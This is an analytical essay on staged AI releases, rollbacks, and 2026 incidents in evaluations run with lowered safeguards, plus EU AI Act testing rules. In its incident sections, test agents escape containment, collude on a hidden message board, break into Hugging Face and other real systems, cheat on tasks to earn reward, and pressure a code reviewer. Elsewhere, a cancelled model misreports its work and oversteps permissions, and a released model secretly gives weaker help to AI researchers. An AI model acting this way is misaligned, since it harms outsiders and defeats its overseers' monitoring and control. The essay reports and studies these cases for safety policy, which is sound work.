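Carlsmith thinks people could plausibly avoid the first form altogether by never letting a single system reach such a position. The other forms are harder to avoid if very capable AI agents work throughout the economy.

Developers have some control over whether a critical try ever happens. A rollback protects people only while the developer can still carry it out, and each stage that gives a system wider access could weaken that ability, even if every earlier stage went well.

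### An algorithm for enlarging the exposed group

Many companies decide by rule of thumb how fast to expand a release. *Balancing Risk and Reward* (Li, Mao and Bojinov, 2023) presents a way to calculate the pace instead. The method was designed for ordinary software updates.

At each stage, some randomly chosen users get the new version and the rest keep the old one. Let $Y_i(1)$ measure how well user $i$ fares with the new version and $Y_i(0)$ how well the same user would fare with the old. After stage $t$, the running total is

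$$R_t=\sum_{k=1}^{t}\;\sum_{i\in\mathcal{T}_k}\bigl(Y_i(1)-Y_i(0)\bigr),$$

where $\mathcal{T}_k$ is the group that got the new version at stage $k$. A negative total is a loss. Before starting, the developer sets a budget $B$, which is a negative number, and a tolerance $\delta$. The chance that the total has fallen to $B$ or below by the end must be no more than $\delta$. The algorithm then works as follows:

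1. Divide the tolerance among the stages. With $T$ stages and equal shares, each gets $\Delta=1-(1-\delta)^{1/T}$.
2. Use the results so far to estimate how good each version is and how uncertain the estimates are. Nobody can observe how users of the new version would have fared with the old one, so the users who kept it stand in for them.
3. Predict the running total for a new group of $m$ users, as a normal distribution with mean $\mu(m)$ and standard deviation $\sigma(m)$. Choose the largest $m$, up to half of the users, for which $\mu(m)-z\,\sigma(m)\geq B$. Here $z$ is the number of standard deviations that corresponds to $\Delta$.
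4. Run the stage and return to step 2. If no group is small enough, give the new version to nobody.

Suppose there are ten stages with 500 users each, a budget of −500 and a tolerance of 5%, as in one set of the paper's simulations. Each stage gets $1-0.95^{0.1}$, or about 0.51%, so $z$ is about 2.57. Individual outcomes have a variance of 10 under either version. The developer starts out knowing almost nothing, so the average quality of each version has a prior mean of zero and a variance of 100. For the first group, the predicted total has a mean of zero, and the condition becomes

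$$2.57\sqrt{200m^2+20m}\leq 500 .$$

The first term under the root comes from doubt about the two versions, and the second from ordinary differences between users. With 13 users the left side is about 474, and with 14 it is about 510. The new version therefore goes to 13 of the first 500 users.

If earlier tests had cut the variance of the developer's estimates from 100 to 1, the first group could have had 132 members. Good laboratory evidence allows a faster start, but the guarantee then depends on that evidence being right.

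The size of the second group depends on how the 13 fared. This table assumes that users of the old version scored zero on average.

| Average effect on the first 13 users | Running total | Size of second group |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | +13 | 250 (the maximum) |
| 0 | 0 | 206 |
| −1 | −13 | about 140 |
| −3 | −39 | 82 |
| −10 | −130 | 27 |

In the last two rows, the algorithm still enlarges the group even though the new version looks clearly worse, because most of the budget is left. It is designed to expand the group quickly without exceeding the budget, so a developer who wants to halt at the first sign of harm has to add a separate rule.

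Li and colleagues also simulated a new version that starts out worse than the old one and improves from stage to stage, like the detours in earlier sections. With a small budget and a low tolerance, the release could fail to reach half of the users even after the new version had become better than the old one. Holding back part of the budget in the early stages led to faster expansion later. A developer who uses up the whole budget while the new version is still worse may have none left once it improves.

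In four sets of 5,000 simulated releases, about 1.2% exceeded the budget, well below the 5% allowed. In a fifth set, the new version got steadily worse and the method failed, because the method sizes each group using earlier results. In the second row of the table, for example, 206 more users get the new version after a first stage that shows no difference. If each of them then loses 3, the total falls to −618, and that one stage exceeds the budget for all ten.

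The total is also a net figure, so small gains for many users can hide a serious injury to one, just as the warehouse robot's good shifts hid its bad ones. The method also assumes that the version one user gets doesn't affect anyone else, which is doubtful for an AI system that might help its users attack other people.

Outsiders such as regulators could use the calculation in reverse, to estimate how much loss an AI company's release schedule implies it is willing to accept. Li and colleagues compared their results with a real six-stage release at LinkedIn, which data scientists had expanded without setting a budget. The actual schedule roughly matched the one the algorithm would produce with a budget of −1,500, part of it held back.

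### GPT-2 and GPT-4o

OpenAI's first well-known staged release was GPT-2, in 2019. The model wrote unusually fluent text for its time, and the company feared that people would use it for spam and fake news. It published the weights of the smallest version (124 million parameters) in February, larger versions in May and August, and the full model (1.5 billion) in November. In *GPT-2: 1.5B Release* (2019), OpenAI wrote that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far and that its detector recognised the full model's text about 95% of the time. OpenAI couldn't have undone any of these steps. It also didn't fully control the pace, because two researchers at Brown University had published their own replica of the full model in August.

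People who know this history well disagree about what to learn from it. OpenAI now presents the GPT-2 release as outsized caution from when it expected a sudden jump. Fortune (2025) reported that Miles Brundage, who worked on that release and later headed policy research at OpenAI, accused the company of rewriting its history. He argues that the slow release of GPT-2 was already iterative deployment, and that the new account biases OpenAI towards releasing a model unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger.

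The record can't show whether staged release prevented harm, because it has no comparison group. Nobody knows what would have happened if OpenAI had published the full GPT-2 model in February 2019. We would expect a lack of misuse if the model was harmless, but also if it was dangerous and the slow release gave people enough time to prepare.

Even with a comparison group, a developer can measure the wrong thing. On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it flatter users and agree with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had done well in the standard tests and in a trial with a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no release test for sycophancy and went ahead. By Sunday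 27 April the problem was obvious. OpenAI changed the model's instructions that night, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

One probable cause was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The trial also measured whether users liked the model, so the fault could raise the score meant to reveal it. Given such scores, an algorithm like the one Li and colleagues designed would have expanded the release as fast as it could. OpenAI later promised to treat problems of this kind as a reason to block a launch and to give more weight to testers' impressions. The rollback worked well because the old version was still available, but it couldn't undo anything people had done on the flattering model's advice.

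### Mythos and Fable

Anthropic started with far fewer users. After using Mythos Preview internally, it gave the model to a restricted set of partners on 7 April 2026, under Project Glasswing. *Anthropic's Project Glasswing* (Willison, 2026) reports that the model had already found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic said it wanted to give the software industry time to prepare its defences, and this stated purpose makes the restricted stage easier to justify than an unexplained delay.

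The public release came two months later and was much less gradual. Fable 5 became available on Anthropic's own service and several cloud platforms on the same day, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases and Temporarily Suspends Claude Fable 5* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to vetted partners |
| 10 June | News breaks that Anthropic will no longer hide a limit on using Fable 5 for AI research |
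| 12 June | The US government bars foreign nationals from both models, and Anthropic suspends them for everyone |
| 26 June | The government approves access to Mythos 5 for some US organisations |
| 30 June | The government lifts the export controls |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns with a stricter classifier |

There were two reversals in June. The first concerned a policy, described in the model's system card, under which the model would secretly give less effective help with requests about developing advanced language models. Goldman (2026) reported that Anthropic walked this back a day after the launch. In *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (2026), Willison quotes the company's apology for "the wrong tradeoff" and notes that it made the limit visible but didn't remove it. If Anthropic had published the system card a week before the model,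 critics could have objected before anyone received a secretly weakened answer.

A US government order forced the second reversal, which took the model offline. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June and covered all foreign nationals, including those employed by the company. A US official confirmed to Bloomberg that the Commerce Department had sent it. Anthropic couldn't reliably check nationality in real time, so it cut off every user.

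Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report from Amazon, whose researchers had bypassed the safeguards and got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities. The model also wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic found that many weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could produce the same demonstration. It nevertheless trained a new classifier, which blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but also flags harmless coding requests more often.

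Most of the public information about the bypass comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in calling it minor, and the government's letter gave no details of its concern. But within three days of the launch, officials had a report of a gap that thousands of hours of testing had not closed. That supports OpenAI's claim that release reveals new failures, however severe this one was. The episode also tested the rollback. Anthropic withdrew a model used by hundreds of millions of people within about a day, but could not withdraw it from only some of them. The public went without Fable 5 for nearly three weeks.

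Anthropic launched Fable with safeguards that were too strict, a choice other developers could copy. It told Fortune (2026) that it expected them to block some harmless requests at first and that it would refine them later. In early data, at least 95% of sessions ran entirely on Fable's own answers, so the inconvenience was limited. A developer who has to adjust safeguards in public should start on the strict side, because a user whose harmless request is blocked can try another tool, but nobody can take back an answer that has already helped an attacker.

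### A model that never came out

GPT-6.1 Astra never reached a public stage. Seetharaman reported for Reuters on 1 September 2026 that OpenAI had already decided the original Astra model needed extra safety layers during development and release. According to Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September and planned to follow it with GPT-6.1 in October.

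Internal tests showed that GPT-6.1 was better than its predecessor at finishing difficult tasks alone. But Zeff (2026) reports in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* that it was less honest with users about what it had and hadn't done. It was also more likely to go ahead without asking permission, sometimes turning to outside tools when that might be unsafe. OpenAI decided to work on the safety of later models instead of releasing it, though iterative deployment might seem to recommend releasing it and learning from the results. GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November, as Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *AI #195* (2026). No user was exposed to GPT-6.1, so there was nothing to roll back. Since the tests had already found the problems, a public release would have added risk mainly to confirm them.

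Ray (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that OpenAI confirmed its decision to shelve the model only after the Wall Street Journal had reported it. Zeff calls such cancellations rare, but perhaps they only seem rare because few become public. Users can see when a release goes wrong, but the public may never learn that a model failed its tests, or that a monitor stopped a dangerous action in time, unless the company chooses to describe it. We therefore can't calculate a failure rate from public cases, because we don't know the total number of failures or attempts.

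### A pilot that loosens review by number of patients

In Utah, each stage involves less human review. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026) describes a state-approved pilot, begun on 5 October 2026, in which an AI system from the company Nolla Health writes new prescriptions for acne. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, the physician reviews the decisions afterwards, and for later patients checks only a weekly sample. The state also started with an easier kind of decision, having already let another company's AI renew prescriptions for nearly 200 common medicines.

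Rare but serious mistakes can fail to appear among 500 patients. If the system makes a serious mistake with one patient in 100, and the physician recognises every mistake, there is a 63% chance of seeing at least one in the first 100 patients. For a mistake that affects one patient in 1,000, the chance is under 10% in the first 100 patients and 39% in the first 500. Even if no mistakes appeared in 500 patients, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.6%, at 95% confidence.

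The first 100 patients are well protected, because the physician can stop a bad prescription before anyone uses it. The next 400 may receive a bad prescription before the physician sees it. After that, only a sample is reviewed, so rare mistakes become much harder to find. If the sample covered a tenth of patients, a mistake that affects one patient in 1,000 would turn up about once in every 10,000 patients.

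These numbers would be alarming for a cancer drug but may be acceptable for acne, since the system can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin, and patients can usually stop using one that irritates them. Restricting what the AI may prescribe probably protects patients more than the review does.

The reported thresholds are also based on numbers of patients, not error rates. Under a rule like Li and colleagues', review would loosen quickly after good results and slowly after bad ones. At the start of December the pilot was two months old, so it was too early to say much about whether 100 and 500 patients were sensible points at which to loosen review.

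### Publishing weights

Developers could withdraw GPT-4o and Fable 5 because both ran on computers the developers controlled. Publishing a model's weights gives up that control. A developer also cannot publish weights to 1% of users and then expand, because any of those users can pass on a copy, so all the staging has to happen before the weights are published.

OpenAI published smaller versions of GPT-2 before larger ones. With gpt-oss, it tested a dangerous copy of the model privately and, as Samaa TV reported, delayed the release for more safety tests. The Chinese company Moonshot took another approach with Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, leaving material about cyberattacks out of the training data. According to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (The Next Web, 2026), this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The model's predecessor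 had scored 33%.

Leaving material out of the training data should last longer than training a model to refuse, because an attacker has to teach the model the missing skill instead of uncovering it. But the measure removed only about a sixth of what the new model would otherwise have gained over the old one (9.5 of 57.5 points). Much of the remaining skill may come from general programming ability, which Moonshot could hardly remove without ruining the product. The omitted material still exists elsewhere, and anyone with the weights can fine-tune the model on it.

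Moonshot released the model on 23 October. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) gives 4 November as the date it published the weights, so Moonshot had twelve days in which it could still have decided to withhold them. If each day of use had a 5% chance of exposing a particular flaw, twelve days would have a 46% chance of exposing it, and sixty days a 95% chance. Because nobody can reverse the publication of weights, it seems worth waiting the extra seven weeks, unless a competitor is about to publish something equivalent anyway.

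Anthropic lists Kimi K2.7, an older Moonshot model, among the models that could reproduce what Fable 5 did in the Amazon report. The US government cut off everyone's access to Fable 5 within about a day. If K2.7's weights are public, as Moonshot's usually are, no government could cut off everyone's access to it.

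## Incidents in tests run with safeguards lowered

A developer deciding whether to release a model wants to know the worst that somebody could do with it. Tests can't measure this if the model refuses dangerous requests, as gpt-oss did in one biology test. Evaluators therefore often use a reduced-safeguard configuration, which is a model with its refusals weakened or its external filters and monitoring switched off. This is quicker than fine-tuning a copy of the model to be dangerous.

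With the safeguards on, a test measures the model and its safeguards together. The developer could then badly underestimate what an attacker would gain by getting round them, as Amazon's researchers did with Fable 5, and couldn't tell how strong the safeguards had to be. But a test with the safeguards lowered runs the model in a more dangerous form than the public will get, before anyone knows how dangerous that form is. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) states that this "is safe only if the evaluation is appropriately contained". Several tests in 2026 didn't meet that condition.

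### The attack on Hugging Face

Models broke out of a closed OpenAI test in July 2026 and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks, each requiring a model to exploit a particular software flaw. OpenAI ran it with tens of thousands of agents at once. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 of them exchanged messages without permission and about 700 joined the attack. Roughly 95% of these agents used an unreleased research model, and the rest used GPT-5.6 Sol, which had already been released publicly.

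In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) said the models had "reduced cyber refusals" and ran without the classifiers that normally block hacking requests. The test also lacked three protections that OpenAI uses elsewhere: standing instructions to stay within bounds, a second model that reviews risky actions, and monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. OpenAI relied instead on what it believed was a "highly isolated environment", in which agents could use the network only to install software.

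The agents exploited software flaws to reach the internet, then used exposed credentials and further flaws to break into other organisations' systems. According to OpenAI's technical report, they ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. The theft of the data could not be undone. The agents also broke into a program run by a customer of the cloud computing company Modal, and misused an account on a service that OpenAI doesn't name.

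OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the technical report describe several earlier signs of trouble.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI noticed | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet against the rules | The leaders who handled the July incidents remained unaware of the message board |
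| 27 June | A security alert led responders to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the board and probing the network | On-call staff advised that they didn't need to stop the run |
| 5 July | Agents had taken administrator control of an internal service | OpenAI rebuilt the service, blocked the known routes and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 19 July | An alert flagged unusual use of internal credentials | OpenAI stopped the tests and connected them to Hugging Face the next day |

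Agents had regained internet access by 8 July, one day after testing resumed, through a flaw that OpenAI didn't know about. They first took data from Hugging Face's servers on 11 July. Hugging Face found the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI didn't discover that its own models were responsible until nine days after they first took data.

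Training had also produced warning signs that OpenAI found only afterwards. In one of the runs that produced the research model, agents increasingly probed the systems around them and shared data they weren't supposed to. Some earned rewards for tasks they had cheated on, which would have reinforced the cheating.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI blocked ExploitGym on 20 July. By 23 July it had shut down the research model's family and locked away the weights. Two days later it stopped all training and use of the model and its derivatives. It later paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes this as the first time the company had paused any part of development over safety.

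The pause was partly a response to the incident, but OpenAI had also concluded that Astra, an unreleased model that played no part in the attack, posed a "Critical" cybersecurity risk. OpenAI's own rules required a pause at that level. In late August, the company's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

OpenAI also made chain-of-thought monitoring compulsory whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning or a test. After the most severe alerts, staff must now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This may be the most useful change, because it makes pausing the default. On 27 June, the responders knew that something was wrong but saw no need to stop.

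### Which safeguards the test had to do without

OpenAI later tested the models with the instructions that had been missing. With ChatGPT's system prompt and surrounding software, the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than 100-fold. Preliminary experiments with the set-up for Codex, OpenAI's coding product, gave a similar result. If the reduction is 100-fold, a test without these protections is as safe as one with them only if its isolation fails a hundredth as often.

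*OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* objects to OpenAI saying that these protections reduce misalignment, since they treat only the symptoms. The objection is fair, because the same model may still misbehave when someone removes the instructions. But an evaluator who wants to complete a test without attacking anyone has good reason to treat the symptoms too.

The measurement needed only some of the conditions in the July test:

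| Condition in the July test | Did the measurement need it? |
|---|---|
| No classifiers against hacking | Yes, because they would have blocked the tasks themselves |
| Weaker refusals | Yes, for the same reason |
| No instructions to stay within bounds | Probably not, provided that models given them solve as many of the intended tasks |
| No monitoring of reasoning | No, because a monitor can watch without changing what the model is able to do |
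| A software service that all agents shared | No, though some tasks needed a way to install software |
| Very long working times | Yes, to find the models' maximum ability |
| Tasks that may be impossible | No |

The tasks that may have been impossible were especially harmful. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been answered correctly by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. Tasks that every model fails can't be used to compare models, so little would have been lost by leaving them out, although a few might have been useful later for testing stronger models.

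ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of its targets can't be exploited through the intended flaw. If that is right, OpenAI's models must have answered at least 70 tasks correctly without using that flaw, and their scores overstated the skill the test was meant to measure. The attack on Hugging Face had a similar cause. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents could already produce the answers they needed, and attacked the company mainly to learn how to fool an automated check on how they had found them. OpenAI had never switched that check on. Its decision to run the test therefore exposed other companies to harm for a score that could have been wrong.

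Monitoring would probably have helped most. OpenAI estimates that the system it had in place by late August would have alerted its security staff more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. OpenAI had used what it learned from the attack to improve its monitors' ability to spot this behaviour, so the system should do well on this incident. The alert might still have come too late for Modal's customer. Agents broke into that customer's program about 44 hours before they first took data from Hugging Face's servers, so an alert 30 hours before the Hugging Face breach would have come after the break-in.

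Still, this was the gradual kind of harm that Nagaraj and Lee think monitoring can prevent. The agents first stole data from Hugging Face about three days after they returned to the internet. Even a monitor that took several hours to raise the alarm could have prevented the theft if someone had then stopped the run.

### The UK AISI and Irregular cases

In a 4 August post, OpenAI (2026) disclosed two more incidents, both in tests by outside evaluators. One evaluator, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), had run a simulated network break-in 122 times with seven models. AISI switched off the developers' classifiers and gave the agents internet access so they could download tools as a human attacker would.

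AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 actions that went beyond the test, in ten of the 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to pressure the person reviewing it. The reviewer refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm. The activity began on 25 July. AISI's general security monitoring flagged it on 28 July, and staff contained it within about an hour.

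Both of GPT-5.6 Sol's actions came from one of its 35 runs. The other nine runs with such actions were Mythos 5's, or 21% of its 43. That is a high rate for behaviour that could harm strangers, but the two models' rates can't be compared fairly. The runs weren't independent, because some agents found and used accounts or instructions that earlier ones had left online. AISI had also misconfigured some prompts, which led agents to believe that they couldn't finish the task without going beyond its limits. Some agents went beyond the limits even with correct instructions.

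The other evaluator was Irregular, a company that tests models for AI developers. It meant to keep its test offline, and the models' instructions said they had no internet access. But a misconfiguration left the connection open, and the name of the fictional target matched a real website's address. An OpenAI model broke into the real site, apparently taking it for part of the exercise.

Anthropic had already reviewed 141,006 test runs after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, and had found six in which Claude models broke into the systems of three organisations through Irregular's environment. The earliest dated from April and went unnoticed for about three months. In the most serious incident, a model reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. Claude Opus 4.7 carried on after recognising that its target was real, while a newer research model stopped. Meta has also said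 its models hacked real systems in tests before release, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* puts the rate at fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations. Even at half that rate, a company that ran 20,000 simulations would have a 63% chance of at least one incident. Anthropic would have had to read about 55,000 records at random for a 95% chance of finding at least one of its six runs. Checking beforehand whether the machines could reach the internet would have taken much less work, and Anthropic lists this check among the precautions that both companies could have taken.

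Irregular also explains that automated monitoring is hard in these tests because the models are supposed to attack things, so most existing tools raise alarms about behaviour the evaluator wants to see. An alarm for any contact with an address outside the test network would avoid much of this problem, because it wouldn't depend on whether an action was hostile. But it would be of little use in a test like AISI's, where agents had permission to use the internet.

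### What the evaluators had accepted

All of these evaluators knowingly ran models in a more dangerous form than the public gets. None of them meant to let the models attack outsiders, but they had different reasons for thinking it wouldn't happen.

OpenAI's trust in the isolation of its tests may have been reasonable in early May, but by 27 June its responders had evidence that agents were using a shared service to get around the network's limits. Resuming the tests on 7 July was therefore a new decision about risk, but OpenAI seems to have treated it as the last step of a repair. The leaders responsible for the response didn't understand what the agents' messages meant, so they couldn't have weighed the risk properly. Blocking the known routes gave little reason for confidence, because the test was meant to show how well the models could find new ones.

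AISI had no such barrier. It knew its agents could reach real people and relied on them to keep to the task. It had judged this risk acceptable for earlier models, but "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced". An evaluator can avoid that mistake by making each approval expire on a set date or whenever a stronger model arrives.

In the Irregular case, nobody had accepted the risk of internet access because nobody knew the access existed. Testing the connection would have helped, but discussing the risks and benefits more carefully would not have.

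The organisations that the models attacked had not agreed to take on any risk. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, asked OpenAI for details of the attack and $100 million worth of computing to build defences. If an evaluator expected to owe that much after a breach, reducing the chance of a breach by one percentage point would be worth $1 million to it. Better isolation and a delay of a few weeks might then seem worth the cost.

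### Whether such tests should continue

Irregular argues that realistic tests are still necessary and that some need controlled internet access, because real attackers use the internet. Without that access, a test could make a model look safer than it is. AISI's critics replied that the models obviously shouldn't have had open internet access, especially after the attack on Hugging Face. Schneier on Security's *Harvard’s Schneier Praises UK AISI’s Evaluation of Frontier AI’s Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports this criticism and security expert Bruce Schneier's defence of the evaluation.

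There is also a case for stopping these tests until containment improves. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that laboratories can no longer guarantee that agents will stay inside a test, and that researchers doubt that better security alone will prevent more escapes. The evaluators did stop for a time. Anthropic halted all its cybersecurity tests on the day it found the first signs of trouble, Irregular paused the affected ones, and OpenAI kept ExploitGym disabled. In Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026), Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, goes further and calls on governments to stop the creation of "superhuman, autonomous AI systems" immediately.

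A pause in testing makes people safer only if the developer also delays release and wide internal use. Otherwise the developer must choose safeguards without knowing what they need to prevent, and attackers might find out first. If release can wait, the case for a pause is strong, because the developer can get most of the same information a few weeks later from a better-isolated test. It can put copies of the necessary tools on machines with no outside connection and leave out tasks that may be impossible.

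Such a test can't show how a model behaves when it can reach real people. AISI will still allow internet access in some tests, but evaluators will have to justify it each time, and monitors will watch the agents as they work. That seems a sensible compromise, provided someone can refuse the request.

### Limits on the outside investigation

OpenAI invited METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to study the Hugging Face attack. Wijk and Cotra from METR and Greenblatt from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They received about 1,300 records of agents' work, including their reasoning, and OpenAI twice invited them back to see more data. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

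OpenAI chose the dates the investigators could examine, and the two sides agreed on seven questions about the models' behaviour. The questions didn't cover the safeguards, OpenAI's own investigation or its planned repairs, so the 100-fold reduction and the alarm a day in advance come from OpenAI alone. The investigators also couldn't run the main model, because OpenAI had locked it away. That made sense for containment but prevented them from testing whether the model would have gone further in other circumstances.

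OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the investigators' report, and it allowed them to quote only 30 passages of the agents' original reasoning. Because the records were so long, the investigators left much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. They found no sign that it had lied to them, but weren't confident that they would have noticed. They acknowledge that when making judgement calls, they considered the risk that a harsh report might deter companies from inviting outsiders in future. They still stand by their conclusions and call the exercise an excellent precedent.

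METR wants broader access in future, with outside experts able to run the models involved and analyse their training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. In the online discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, one commenter blamed OpenAI for "extremely restrictive terms" and asked for the kind of access that air-crash investigators get. If companies won't grant it voluntarily, the commenter wants legislators to consider requiring it after sufficiently serious incidents.

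## Law on exploratory tests and internal use

OpenAI, AISI and Irregular largely set their own conditions for the tests that went wrong in 2026. Developers have less freedom when they test high-risk AI systems on real people in the European Union. The EU's AI Act of 2024 allows such tests only if people can undo the system's decisions, which is the clearest legal limit on irreversible exploration.

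### Testing a high-risk system on real people

A system is high-risk under the Act if it does certain sensitive work, such as ranking job applicants, marking exams or helping to run a power grid, or if it is a safety component in certain products, such as lifts and medical devices. The current rules for testing one in real-world conditions before it goes on sale are in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 60*. A developer must meet every condition, and these are the main ones:

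- **Plan.** The developer writes down the test's aims, methods, place, participants, length and monitoring.
- **Approval.** The national market surveillance authority must approve the test and the plan. If it hasn't answered within 30 days, the test counts as approved, except in countries whose law doesn't allow approval by silence.
- **Time limit.** The test may last six months. The developer can extend it by another six after notifying the authority and explaining why.
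- **Consent.** Participants must agree after learning what the test is for, how long it will last and what inconvenience it may cause. They can leave at any time without giving a reason. Police tests can go ahead without consent if asking for it would make the test impossible, but then neither the test nor its outcome may have any negative effect on the people involved.
- **Oversight.** Qualified people with the authority to act must supervise the test, and the developer must protect participants who are vulnerable because of age or disability.
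- **Reversibility.** The system's predictions, recommendations and decisions must be ones that "can be effectively reversed and disregarded".

If a serious incident occurs, the developer must report it and act at once to limit the harm, or else suspend or end the test. The developer is also liable for any damage.

An example of a test that meets the legal requirements is a software company's trial of a program that ranks job applications at two hospitals. The approved plan covers 500 applicants a month for six months, all of whom have agreed to take part. A recruiter reads every application and can ignore the ranking, and the hospitals keep each post open for two weeks so that rejected applicants can ask for another look.

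Now suppose the program sends the offers and rejections itself, and each offer is binding at once. The company can delete a mistaken rejection from its records, but by then somebody else has the job. This version fails even if the company meets every other condition, because it can't effectively reverse the rejection.

The time limit restricts what the company can learn. With 3,000 applicants in six months, a fault that affects one applicant in 1,000 has a 95% chance of occurring at least once. For a fault that affects one in 10,000, the chance is 26%, or 45% if the company extends the test to a year.

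The reversibility condition in Article 60 also omits content, although the Act's definition of an AI system lists "predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions" as examples of output. A program that writes to applicants could reveal someone's medical history in a letter, and withdrawing the letter would not undo the disclosure. The condition doesn't mention stolen data or copied weights either.

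According to *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, the rules on testing have applied since 2 August 2026. The requirements for high-risk systems like the hospital program don't apply until 2 December 2027, and those for systems in products such as lifts don't apply until 2 August 2028. A company that sold the program today would therefore seem to have fewer duties under the Act than one that tested it first, though data protection and employment law would apply to both.

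### The exemption for laboratory work

Article 2(8) of the EU AI Act exempts research, testing and development until the developer puts the system or model on the market or into service, but it doesn't exempt testing in real-world conditions. AGORA's *EU AI Act* (2024), a copy of the original text, defines this as temporarily testing a system "for its intended purpose", outside a laboratory or simulation, to gather data and check that the system complies with the Act.

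That definition depends on what the developer intended. If OpenAI had run its July test in Paris, the test would probably have counted as laboratory work, because OpenAI meant to keep the agents on a closed network and wanted to measure their hacking ability, not their compliance with the Act. It would then have needed no approved plan or anyone's consent, even though the agents ended up on another company's servers. A court might decide that the test became a real-world one when the agents got out, but by then it would be too late to require prior approval.

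The exemption wouldn't have covered everything, because some of the agents used GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had already released. Other Union law still applies to exempt research, and victims of an attack could still go to court. But the Act contains no duty to prevent the accident. Lawmakers could create one by basing the rule on what a system could reach if its isolation failed, rather than on where the developer meant to keep it.

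Even a test that deliberately includes internet access might not count as real-world testing. AISI gave its agents internet access but asked them to attack a simulated network, which is hard to describe as testing a general-purpose model for its intended purpose.

Pistillo (2025), in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, calls it an open question whether the Act covers a developer's use of AI inside its own company. The best argument that it does is that "putting into service" includes supplying a system for the developer's own use in the Union. The European Commission's guidelines also give use "for internal processes" as an example of placing a general-purpose model on the market.

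However, the Act exempts systems that a developer builds and uses solely for scientific research. Pistillo concludes that internal use could bring a system under the Act unless this exemption applies, and that work done before internal use begins is arguably exempt. A model that helps the legal department would then be covered, but a potentially more dangerous one that only runs experiments might not be. It is also unclear how "in the Union" applies to a company that does its research in California and has a few staff in Dublin.

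### Sandboxes, vehicles and aircraft

A developer can also test a system in a regulatory sandbox, where a public authority supervises development and testing for a limited time under an agreed plan. Articles 57 to 59 set the rules. Each member state must have at least one sandbox running, alone or with other states, by 2 August 2027, a year later than the Act first required. The EU's AI Office may open another, mainly for systems whose developer also made the underlying general-purpose model.

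The main attraction for a developer is that following the plan and the authority's guidance in good faith protects it from administrative fines for breaking the Act, though it remains liable to anyone the experiment injures. This seems a sensible way to encourage testing, because the developer can admit a mistake to the regulator without being fined, and victims can still claim compensation. If nothing can effectively reduce a significant risk, the authority can temporarily or permanently suspend the test or the developer's participation.

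The authority and the developer agree on the safeguards for any real-world test inside a sandbox. The articles on sandboxes don't themselves require decisions to be reversible. Article 59 sets a stricter rule for developers of certain public-interest systems, who may reuse personal data collected for another purpose only if this leads to no decisions affecting the people the data describes.

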